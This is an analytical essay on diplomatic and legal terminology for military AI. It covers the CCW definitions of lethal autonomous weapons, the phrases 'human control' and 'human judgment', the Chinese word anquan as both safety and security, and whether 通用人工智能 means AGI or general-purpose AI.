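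Some weapons belong to neither category. Suppose the munition attacks only tanks but has no radio link. It is not unacceptable, because it neither kills indiscriminately nor learns, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can recall or suspend it. Jamming could cause the same problem in flight by cutting the link to a munition that was acceptable at launch.

China also left the list open, writing that the characteristics "should include but not limited to" these five. If a weapon must have every listed characteristic to be banned, adding more would narrow the ban even further. China did ask for more specific criteria on autonomy and evolution, which suggests it knew these two were hard to apply.

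Seven European states, including France and Germany, also proposed to ban some weapons and regulate others. Their ban would cover fully autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, a record of the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Unlike under the Chinese proposal, a weapon would not also have to kill indiscriminately or learn. The European ban could therefore cover a munition that attacks only tanks if nobody controlled it, while the Chinese ban could not.

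### Control or judgment?

Campaigners and many governments want to require "meaningful human control" over weapons. The phrase, which the British group Article 36 popularised from 2013, has no agreed definition. Its supporters generally mean that someone must understand the weapon and the situation, and have the time and the power to intervene. The Pentagon instead requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that no one has to operate the weapon by hand.

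A commander exercises judgment if they know how the munition behaves and check that the area contains no civilian vehicles before launching it, even if nobody watches the flight. But that judgment can become outdated. If farmers drive tractors into the area an hour later and the software mistakes one for a tank, only someone who still controls the munition can prevent the strike.

But human control can also be ineffective. An operator watching 30 drones on a poor video feed has a recall button for each but may not know when to press it. Some defences must also fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, for example, can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and strictly requiring human control of every engagement might make it useless. The words "meaningful" and "appropriate" do not specify how much control or judgment is enough, and they are as open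 to interpretation as "significantly" was in the missile agreements of 1972.

The experts tried to combine the two ideas in their draft of December 2025, the *Rolling Text* (2025), which called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In January 2026 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move made the phrase look more like a new obligation.

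By September the wording was "control and human judgment", in which "human" may describe only the judgment. Read literally, this could allow a computer to exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended applying "human" to both words. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece told the meeting that it preferred the earlier wording but could accept the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

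Turkey put a narrower reading on record in a unilateral statement on 4 September. It said the phrase creates no legal standard beyond the existing laws of war and does not require constant, direct human control of a weapon in every phase of its use. Russia later took a similar position, calling human control an important element but wanting each state to choose the "forms and methods", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Under that approach, two states could both promise human control and run their weapons quite differently.

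### The text of September 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, and to kill someone by doing so, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The recallable munition fits this description. Like the Pentagon's definition, paragraph 25 applies whether or not anyone could stop the weapon, and it includes none of China's last three conditions. China still joined the consensus and welcomed the report. It had given up little, because the description does not prejudge future understandings or make any weapon illegal.

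In den Bosch read out several understandings before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript. The words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, so neither a system's main function nor its designers' purpose matters. The group had considered definitions based on purpose and not adopted them. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the holder's purpose is decisive. A capability is easier to test than an intention, but a software change can add or remove a capability overnight.

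He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which limits what the paragraph covers. It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A munition that the crew sends against a tank column they have just seen at a bridge may therefore fall outside the description, while one sent to look for any tanks in the area falls within it, because the machine selects which ones to attack. This makes sense if the ability to select a target is the core of the concept, as the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) argues. But the same munition can be used in both ways, which fits awkwardly with a definition that depends on what a system is capable of.

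The chair's understandings are part of the negotiating record, but they would carry more weight as an agreed statement.

Each change of wording affected how many weapons the text covers. In January the chair put "identify" back beside "select and engage", and added a subparagraph to reassure delegations that feared this third function would narrow the scope. The June draft spoke of "functionally integrated" components, but the final text requires only that they operate together. In den Bosch thought the new wording meant the same thing and avoided a term that delegations might interpret differently.

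That is doubtful, as the lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A military weather station may send data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The station was not part of the weapon under the old wording, but it might be under the new one. In a network that links many sensors to many weapons, the combination that counts as the weapon could change from one attack to the next. States that must review new weapons for legality might then have to review equipment that is not a weapon.

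The July draft also prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if nobody could anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the laws of war require. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) singled out this prohibition in its comments. Such a rule would cover weapons that learn in unpredictable ways, which is the danger behind China's fifth condition, even if they did not meet the other four conditions.

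Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it also wanted to negotiate from the report.

### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The convention's review conference met in Geneva in the third week of November 2026. Most states there supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate for the negotiations (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

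*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the negotiating text changed. By Thursday evening, it included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday the term "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to explain. At around two on Saturday morning, the text still provided for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate". By half past three both were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

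Løvold, a critic of both governments, treats the loss of "negotiate" as a defeat for the treaty's supporters. The verb alone may matter less than Løvold suggests. In 2019, on Russia's proposal, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. The important difference is that the 2019 mandate called for a convention, whereas the Geneva one calls for an "instrument", which could be a binding protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines. The parties left that choice for later, and the consensus rule lets Russia, the United States or any other party block a protocol.

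### Nuclear weapons in Lima, military AI in Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, while the Geneva talks were still going on. The White House announced that the two leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Chinese government reported the same.

Chinese-language reports commonly render the commitment as 维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. Grammatically, this can mean that humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as in the English, or that the leaders uphold a decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. The context favours the first reading, and both exclude a computer that launches missiles by itself. A treaty drafter would still want to rearrange the Chinese, because in the second reading "use" could also include aiming the missile and flying it to its target.

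The statement does not cover what happens before the decision. A president who had ten minutes to respond to a warning produced by software, and who chose from options ranked by software, would still be the one deciding. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon had already gone further by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. The two leaders did not jointly adopt that broader promise.

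The Shenzhen statements of November 2026 cover much more than nuclear weapons, and the two governments' accounts differ more. After President Trump met Xi there, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

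The usual Chinese for that phrase, 始终处于人类控制之下, has been part of Beijing's diplomatic vocabulary since Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. There it applies to AI in general. Bessent was speaking only of military decisions, so the two accounts differ both in the obligation and in what it applies to. (How people might lose control of AI systems in general is a separate dispute.)

Journalists have treated the possible obligations as interchangeable. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, also describes humans as "involved" and "in the loop", though the article does point out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. In practice the obligations are quite different, as three weapons show:

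| Weapon | Is a person involved? | Does a person decide what to attack? | Can a person stop it after launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A munition that finds its own tanks, with a recall link | Yes, the crew launches it | No | Yes |
| A missile without a radio link, fired at a ship that an officer chose | Yes | Yes | No |
| A system that selects targets and fires by itself, using data that an analyst prepared | Yes, the analyst | No | No |

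A duty to be involved is the weakest obligation, and all three weapons satisfy it. Even the analyst who prepared the data weeks earlier was involved. A duty to decide would rule out the recallable munition and the Phalanx gun in its automatic mode, which helps explain why governments with such weapons avoid promising it. A duty to keep control would allow the munition but might rule out the missile, although armies have fired such missiles for decades and few people regard them as autonomous.

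China's phrase "always under human control" is less demanding than it sounds in English. In its 2022 paper, China used it for weapons that people can suspend at any time, and did not require a person to approve each attack. The Tsinghua glossary also counts an off switch as part of human control. An American may therefore take the phrase to mean that an officer chooses every target, when a Chinese official could accept a weapon that chooses its own targets as long as someone can switch it off.

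Neither government has published a joint text that settles the matter. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement released after the talks. There is therefore no agreed wording in English or Chinese to compare, and no record of which military decisions the leaders had in mind, when a human must take part, or whether that person must be able to overrule the machine.

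## AI safety and AI security: one word in Chinese

Chinese normally uses one word, anquan (安全), for both safety and security. In English engineering usage, safety concerns unintended harm, as when a self-driving car brakes on a motorway because its software has mistaken a shadow for a wall. Security concerns deliberate harm, as when an attacker tampers with the software to make the car brake. Chinese engineers know the difference. German (Sicherheit) and Russian (bezopasnost) also have one word for both.

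Anquan also has a political use, which matters more in diplomacy. China's National Security Law of 2015 lists the interests that national security (国家安全) protects, beginning with 国家政权, the state's political power, which in China means Communist Party rule. Even academic work mixes the different senses. For example, *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025) was funded by a project on national security law, and Weng studies national security policy at the Central Party School, but the paper warns of an AI "Chernobyl accident", which sounds like a pure safety problem.

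### The framework and its translators

The best-known Chinese document on the subject is the 人工智能安全治理框架, whose official English version is titled *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released it on 9 September 2024. It sets out principles, a classification of risks, technical and governance measures, and guidelines for developers, service providers and users. The framework is not binding, but Chinese standards bodies have used it to plan binding standards.

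The framework divides its risks into "AI's inherent safety risks" (内生安全风险), which come from models, data and computer systems, and "safety risks in AI applications" (应用安全风险). The first group includes unreliable output and bias. It also includes stolen model parameters, deliberate backdoors and leaked data, which an English-speaking engineer would call security problems. The second group ranges from phishing emails to "cognitive warfare", and includes the possibility that AI escapes human control, which the framework lists under ethics.

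China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) translated the same headings as "endemic" and "application" risks, using neither "safety" nor "security", and described the framework's principles as principles of AI security. A reader who knew only this account would have thought the document was about security, although its official English title uses the word "safety".

The official translators did not always translate anquan as "safety" either. The opening principles commit China to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" and to equal emphasis on development and security, both set phrases in Xi Jinping's security policy with established English translations. Two lines later, the translators use "safety" for the same Chinese word in the goal of preventing "AI safety risks".

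Elsewhere, one sentence describes AI-generated content as a possible threat to the "safety" of citizens' lives and property, to "national security" and to "ideological security". All three are kinds of anquan in Chinese, but an English reader sees one ordinary safety concern and two political ones.

In technical passages, the translators seem to have followed English usage, writing "AI safety hazards" and "AI security threats". But they were not consistent. One measure calls for more "AI safety talents" in the body text and for talent in "AI safety and security" in the summary table.

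TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released a second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. It adds a third group, "derivative" risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes these as indirect effects such as lost jobs and heavy electricity use. The new version also grades risks at five levels, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025).

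*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the official English now translates anquan as "safety" throughout, although one passage it quotes refers to "security flaws". A single translation is easier to follow, but it makes the Chinese agenda look more like the Western one than it is. The paper notes that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and in the official English that control is also part of "safety". TC260's May 2026 guidelines on "ethics-safety" even cover intellectual property, according to *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (SESEC, 2026).

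Other Chinese publications translate 安全 as both "safety" and "security". The China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) uses "safety" for the framework, but below it is a link to an earlier story headlined "security governance framework". Two articles in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering also differ, although Qi Jiayin and Fang Binxing co-wrote both. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates 安全治理, a phrase also in the framework's title, as "security governance", while *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究* (Li, Qi and Fang) translates 安全风险评估 as "safety risk assessment".

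### When the choice changes the policy

Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed to "exchange information on AI anquan risks". The Chinese sentence would be the same whether the English text said "safety" or "security". If it said "safety", American officials would expect to share test results showing how models fail, which they could accept fairly easily. If it said "security", they might have to discuss weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, including in the systems that protect American models from theft by China, and they would probably refuse.

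The set phrase 发展和安全并重 (equal emphasis on development and anquan) has a similar problem. If anquan is translated as "safety", the phrase would sound like a promise to give model testing as much weight as economic growth, but if it is translated as "security", the phrase is a general party slogan that doesn't commit China to treating AI models in any particular way. *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (姚) gives a near-identical Chinese phrase and uses "balancing innovation with security" in English, which also narrows "development" to innovation.

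According to its text, the framework implements Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) quotes the Initiative's aim of improving AI's 安全性, 可靠性, 可控性 and 公平性 in *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024). The official English translation of the Initiative has "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", while the framework's English text has "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent". Only the translation had changed, but a reader of the two English texts could conclude that China's aim had moved from resisting hackers to preventing accidents.

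"Controllable" is also ambiguous. Chinese banking regulators used 安全可控, "secure and controllable", in rules on bank technology, and foreign companies took the phrase to mean a preference for Chinese suppliers. A decade later, an official quoted by China Daily said that the second version would promote a "safe, trustworthy and controllable" AI ecosystem, which sounds like the language of researchers who worry about losing control of AI.

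The framework's entry on supply chains lists foreign "technology barriers and export restrictions" among AI's inherent safety risks, because they can cut off chips and software. If the United States promised in English to help reduce "AI safety risks", and China read the term in the framework's sense, China could cite American limits on chip exports as a breach. This would be a weak legal argument unless the agreement referred to the framework, but it would be easy to make in public.

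### Counting the company that anquan keeps

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure such differences. They collected official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, mostly from 2023 to 2025, and built a network of 50 frequent terms for each jurisdiction. They linked terms that tended to appear in the same 15-word window.

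In the Chinese network, 安全 (anquan) has the highest degree centrality, at 0.286, so it is linked to 14 of the 49 other terms. "Risk" ranks highest in the American network, at 0.388, and "high risk" in the European one, at 0.367. Guo and Zhang conclude that anquan is a "super-node" connecting technical and political matters.

They also measured which words appear near "safety" or anquan more often than chance would predict. Their score is log₂[P(x,y)/(P(x)P(y))] divided by −log₂P(x,y), where P is the share of windows that contain a given word or pair of words. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the two words appear together as often as chance would predict.

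| Texts | Term | Closest neighbour | Next closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 安全 | stability (稳定), 0.242 | evaluation or testing (测评), 0.226 |
| United States | safety | robustness, 0.383 | reliability, 0.342 |
| European Union | safety | health, 0.517 | security, 0.319 |

On this evidence, Guo and Zhang argue that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name. In their account, China treats safety as a question of social order, the United States as one of engineering and Europe as one of product regulation. They call this "structural incommensurability" and consider it a barrier that better technical coordination cannot remove.

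The figures do not support such a strong conclusion. The paper's appendix gives "safety" a degree centrality of 0.286 in the American and European networks, the same as 安全 (anquan) in the Chinese one. 安全 ranks first in China because the other Chinese terms have fewer links. It also does little to connect other terms. On the paper's measure of how often a term lies on the shortest path between others, 安全 scores 0.051, well below "algorithm" at 0.286 and "R&D" at 0.298.

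The American result is also based on very little text. "Safety" occurs 26 times in the American documents, while 安全 occurs 196 times in the Chinese ones. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows, as many as a single use of the word would produce. The Chinese result is better supported, since 稳定 appears in 135 windows, 128 of which also contain 安全. The European result is based on many more passages, but the EU's AI Act repeats the formula "health, safety and fundamental rights", which probably explains much of this result.

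The translation problem also affects the comparison. "Security" is a separate term from "safety" in the American and European networks, while 安全 covers both in the Chinese one, so some of the apparent difference between political systems comes from the languages. The link with stability is still informative, and it fits the framework's concern with ideology and social order. But the framework also covers robustness, attacks on models and AI help with biological weapons, so China's agenda overlaps with the American one and extends further.

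### A change of name that Chinese hides

The British government announced its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the acronym AISI. The government wanted to stress national security and criminal misuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, but both names are ordinarily translated into Chinese as 人工智能安全研究所. A literal translation therefore hides the change, and Chinese readers can learn of it only if the writer adds the English names or explains the new priorities. The American AI Safety Institute's change of name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 is easy to see in Chinese, because the new name contains neither "safety" nor "security".

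Official translations have the same problem. NCSC's *安全AI系统开发指南* (2024) is the Chinese edition of guidelines on "secure" AI development from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and their partners. It uses 安全 for "secure" in the title, and in the acknowledgements for both "security" in Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and "safety" in Stanford University's Center for AI Safety. A translator could reasonably turn the title back into English as "Guidelines for developing safe AI systems", which would describe a different document.

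English usage is not entirely settled either. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) lists harmonised terminology among the field's needs, though not among the ten it ranks as most important. Its agenda for AI security also covers AI agents that attack the systems running them, which many researchers would call a safety problem. An English-speaking delegation would need to agree on its own definitions before asking for Chinese ones.

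### A second word

*Not All anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) uses the British case to argue that Chinese engineering needs a separate word for security. Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, starts from the rough rule that safety is about whether a system will harm its surroundings, and security is about whether threats in its surroundings will harm the system. The two require different evidence. Safety engineers analyse hazards and failure rates, while security engineers study attackers, access rights and weak points.

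Zhao's main example is a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every identified hazard. An attacker gets past the check on software updates and installs an update that changes how the car perceives objects. This is a security failure that defeats a safety claim. If the Chinese review papers describe everything as an anquan problem, the reviewers may check only the list of hazards and not ask for evidence about the update system. Zhao also notes that the specialist term "security-informed safety" becomes 安全知悉的安全, or "anquan-informed anquan".

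The proposal is to keep 安全 for safety and use 安保 (anbao) for security, adding 性 when the word describes a property:

| English | Proposed Chinese |
|---|---|
| safety | 安全, 安全性 |
| security | 安保, 安保性 |
| AI safety | 人工智能安全 |
| AI security | 人工智能安保 |
| cybersecurity | 网络安保 |
| information security | 信息安保 |

Under this scheme, the renamed British institute would be the 人工智能安保研究所, and the change of name would be obvious in Chinese. Zhao considered 安防 but found it too closely tied to burglar alarms and video surveillance. 安保 already refers to protecting people and property, as in a Chinese–Peruvian arrangement for guarding Chinese staff and projects. Zhao does not mention the five nuclear powers' glossary, which already separates 安全 from 安保 and would have supported the proposal.

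Zhao accepts that established usage is the greatest obstacle. The Cybersecurity Law (网络安全法) and the Data Security Law (数据安全法) both use 安全, as do many national standards. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) presents AI anquan as more complex than, but related to, 网络安全 and 数据安全, and a new word would remove the term they share. Zhao therefore wants writers to keep official names and add the new term, with the English in brackets at first use. Some engineers will also find that 安保 suggests physical guarding more than cryptography. Others may object that safety and security overlap too much to separate. Zhao replies that engineers must be able to tell two things apart before they can study how one affects the other, and the car example supports this.

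The proposal is less useful to diplomats because it leaves out the political meaning of 安全. Zhao offers no term for "ideological security" (意识形态安全), which is neither freedom from accidents nor protection against hackers. A treaty that used 安全 and 安保 correctly would still have to specify whether either term covered political content.

### "Information security" and "cybersecurity"

Russia and China have had that argument with the United States before, over computer networks. A 2009 agreement among members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, including both countries, has an annex that defines "information security" as protecting individuals, society and the state from harmful effects in the "information space". Another annex lists among the threats the spread of information that damages other countries' political systems or their spiritual and cultural life. American officials prefer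 "cybersecurity", by which they mean protecting computers, networks and the data on them. Hacking a newspaper's website to take it down is a cybersecurity incident, but publishing an accurate article that embarrasses a foreign government is not. Such an article could still be a threat to information security in the wider sense.

Washington worried that promising to protect "information security" would endorse censorship. The risk is easy to miss in technical texts, where "information security" and "cybersecurity" often mean the same thing. Zhao notes that three Chinese standards for connected vehicles have 信息安全 (information security) in their Chinese titles and "cybersecurity" in their English ones. Treating the terms as interchangeable is harmless in a rule about a car's electronics, but would not be in a treaty on what people may publish.

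Experts from the two countries tried to settle the vocabulary unofficially. In 2011 the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, and Moscow State University's Information Security Institute published joint definitions of 20 terms in English and Russian. The Russian experts regarded cyber matters as only one part of information security, so the teams began with the narrower field, where agreement was easier. They defined cybersecurity as the ability of cyberspace to resist intentional and unintentional threats, and to respond and recover. This covers power failures as well as hacking, much as bezopasnost does. A second report in 2014 brought the total to 40 terms.

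Neither government is known to have adopted these definitions in an official agreement. When Presidents Obama and Putin announced measures in June 2013 to reduce the risk of conflict over computer incidents, they referred to threats "to or in the use of" information and communications technologies. Diplomats at the United Nations have used similar wording. This wording avoids both disputed terms and leaves open whether content can be a threat. It was enough for the two presidents to agree on a hotline for serious computer incidents, because the two sides could report an attack on a power grid without agreeing on whether a newspaper article can be a threat.

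The disagreement was visible in the cyber talks because Russian and American officials used different words. But in English-language AI talks, Chinese and American officials can both say "AI safety", and the Chinese term may include the political content that the Americans had refused to cover under "information security". The framework's first entry under cyberspace risks is "information and content safety".

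## AGI and general-purpose AI: one term in Chinese

Chinese also uses one term, 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), for two ideas that have separate names in English. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The other is general-purpose AI, which people can use for many tasks whether or not it equals human ability. A chatbot that translates menus, drafts letters and writes computer code is general-purpose AI, but whether it is also AGI depends on whose definition one uses.

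The ambiguity comes from the adjective 通用 (tongyong), which means "general" or "for all uses". A charger that fits many phones, for example, is 通用. In English, "general" can describe the intelligence, as in "artificial general intelligence", or the purpose, as in "general-purpose AI". In Chinese, 通用 comes before the whole phrase 人工智能 (rengong zhineng), the ordinary word for AI, so the combined term can have either meaning.

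Suppose a Chinese ministry promises to develop 通用人工智能. An American official who reads this as "AGI" may conclude that China has joined a race to build a machine as capable as a person, and that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage. One who reads it as "general-purpose AI" will see an industrial policy of subsidies for data centres and for models that hospitals and factories can use. According to *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026), fear that China might reach AGI first became a key reason for American limits on advanced chip exports.

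### Nine years of official uses

China's cabinet, the State Council, used the term in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), in the phrase 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. Chan translates this as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories". *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Matthew Johnson's 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, uses "general artificial intelligence" instead of "AGI". The grammar also allows a third reading, in which 通用 describes the mathematical models and not the AI. The phrase names a research topic, not a national goal, and does not mention human-level ability.

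Later commentators have overlooked this early use. Johnson quotes the phrase, but then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming 通用人工智能. *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, describes the five-year plan of March 2026 as the first major national policy document to refer explicitly to AGI. But the 2017 plan contains the same six characters, so either it referred to AGI first or neither plan clearly refers to it.

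In late April 2023 the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party, issued the instruction 要重视通用人工智能发展. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translates this as an instruction to attach importance to "the development of general artificial intelligence". No previous Politburo readout had promoted it. Heide notes that 通用人工智能 has three possible translations, depending on context, and uses the one that keeps the ambiguity. In the same sentence, the Politburo called for an innovation ecosystem and attention to risks, which would suit either AGI or general-purpose AI.

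State newspapers then tried to explain the term. The People's Daily contrasted it with 专用人工智能, specialised AI, which can only do particular tasks. Chan takes the article as evidence that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI. But the passage Chan quotes also gives "strong AI" as another name for 通用人工智能 and compares its reasoning to a person's. Researchers normally use "strong AI" for human-level AI, or for a machine with a real mind. The newspaper's example was a more modest system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task. Many chatbots can do that, so the article supports reading the term as either AGI or general-purpose AI.

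Beijing's city government issued its own measures a few weeks later. Chan translates "通用人工智能" in their title, 北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施, as "General-Purpose AI", and Heide translates it as "General Artificial Intelligence". Most of the measures would fit any policy for the AI industry. The city planned to pool computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, and to subsidise it for teams that train large models. It also wanted more training data, and uses for AI in medicine, finance and driverless cars. Chan finds "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeable in such documents.

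However, the city also wanted to explore "new paths" to 通用人工智能 through robots and brain-inspired systems. Heide also notes the city's interest in aligning AI with human intentions, a central subject of safety research at some leading laboratories. "AGI" suits those passages better. A translator who uses one English term throughout the document will probably mistranslate part of it.

### Twelve characters in the five-year plan

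The most important use of the term so far is in Chapter 12 of the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), which covers the years to 2030. A sentence on innovation in AI agents, robots and other technologies ends with the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Of the several English versions of this phrase, two are by contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) and one is in Euclera's full translation of the plan, *15th Five Year Plan*.

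| Translator | English version |
|---|---|
| Triolo, in DigiChina | "explore" the development of artificial general intelligence |
| Costigan, in DigiChina | exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI |
| Trivium China | explore development paths for general artificial intelligence |
| Euclera | exploring pathways towards general AI |

Two of the four translations contain "toward" or "towards", which has no counterpart in the Chinese. 发展路径 literally means "development path", so the clause could be about reaching something that does not exist yet or about how to develop something that already exists.

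The plan's next sentence is weak evidence that 通用人工智能 means general-purpose AI. It promotes 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) alongside 行业专用模型 (models for particular industries), and 通用大模型 does not imply human-level ability. This supports the general-purpose reading only if 通用 has the same meaning in both sentences. Euclera's translators wrote "general" in the first sentence and "general-purpose" in the second.

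But the same two sentences also support the opposite conclusion. Chinese companies were already selling general-purpose models in March 2026, and the second sentence covers those, so the drafters had little reason to "explore" paths to them. They more likely meant something more capable than existing models, but didn't specify how much more.

The forum post title *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* claims more than the official text supports. The text commits the government only to exploring the technology, and the Chinese term it uses can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The post's author also complained that AGI had received less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and inferred that the drafters probably did not understand its importance, but they may not have been writing about AGI.

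The post and the commentaries also overlook a second passage. The plan's box of research tasks includes, under brain science, 构建类脑通用智能系统, which Euclera translates as "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a much stronger verb than "explore", and a system modelled on the brain is closer to AGI than to a tool for many industries. This entry is arguably closer to mentioning AGI than the Chapter 12 clause, which Costigan considers the closest the plan gets. It still doesn't set human ability as the standard, since a system can copy some features of a brain without matching what a person can do.

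### The case that China means AGI

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), say the supposed difference in meaning is a myth. They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, while a colleague, Pei Wang, proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order but stayed with "AGI" because people might misunderstand "GAI". Hannas and Chang's team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term.

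This is good evidence about scientific writing, but a term's later meaning can differ from its original one, and the brackets suggest that some writers feel a need to show which sense they intend. The five-year plan includes "REITs" in brackets after the Chinese for real estate investment trusts, but it has nothing in brackets after 通用人工智能.

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an article in the Chinese army's newspaper, makes its meaning clear. It uses the Chinese term once and the letters "AGI" from then on, and an editor's note describes AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans. Rong and Hu both work at China's National Defense University, and Hu designed the army's first large-scale computer war game. They ask whether anyone could control such a system, and they warn of a surprise strike by an adversary's AGI. Senior military thinkers in China have therefore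 considered AGI in the sense that worries the US government. The article does not show that China has an AGI weapons programme, however, and its English translator found no visible follow-up.

The best institutional evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu founded in 2020 after many years at American universities. The city government and two national ministries backed it. Johnson describes its task as building agents with core human cognitive abilities. According to the institute's brochure, it set up a state key laboratory for 通用人工智能 with Peking University in 2023. "AGI" is clearly the right translation for this institute's work, which the state funds.

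Johnson also argues that research on general intelligence and the spread of AI through the economy support each other. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* similarly presents exposure to real-world problems as part of China's pursuit of general AI. A government busy putting AI into factories could therefore also want AGI. A researcher who believes that intelligence develops through contact with the physical world would want AI in factories too.

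Johnson counts too much as evidence of official Chinese interest in AGI. In June 2025 the industry ministry discussed 通用大模型, the ordinary term for general-purpose models, and Johnson concludes that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. He also takes the Alibaba head's claim that AGI is a certainty as a sign of what the party-state now believes. His provincial evidence has the same weakness. A general AI contest in Anhui attracted more than 300 teams, and winners who set up in the province could get large subsidies, but Chinese provinces recruit companies in most industries this way.

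### The case that China means general-purpose AI

CSET's own translators disagree with Hannas and Chang. In a note to their English version of *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan 2025), an interview with the founder of BIGAI, they say they chose "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually use the Chinese term to mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. That rule is sensible for government documents but odd for this interview, because Zhu wants to model human cognition and tests AI with tasks inspired by infant development.

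Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in June 2025 that there was little evidence of an AGI effort directed by the Chinese leadership, and that talk of a race served Western companies. He also noted that the Chinese term has two meanings. The introduction to the English version of Rong and Hu's article summarises this argument and adds the important concession that Ó hÉigeartaigh could not see into China's defence sector.

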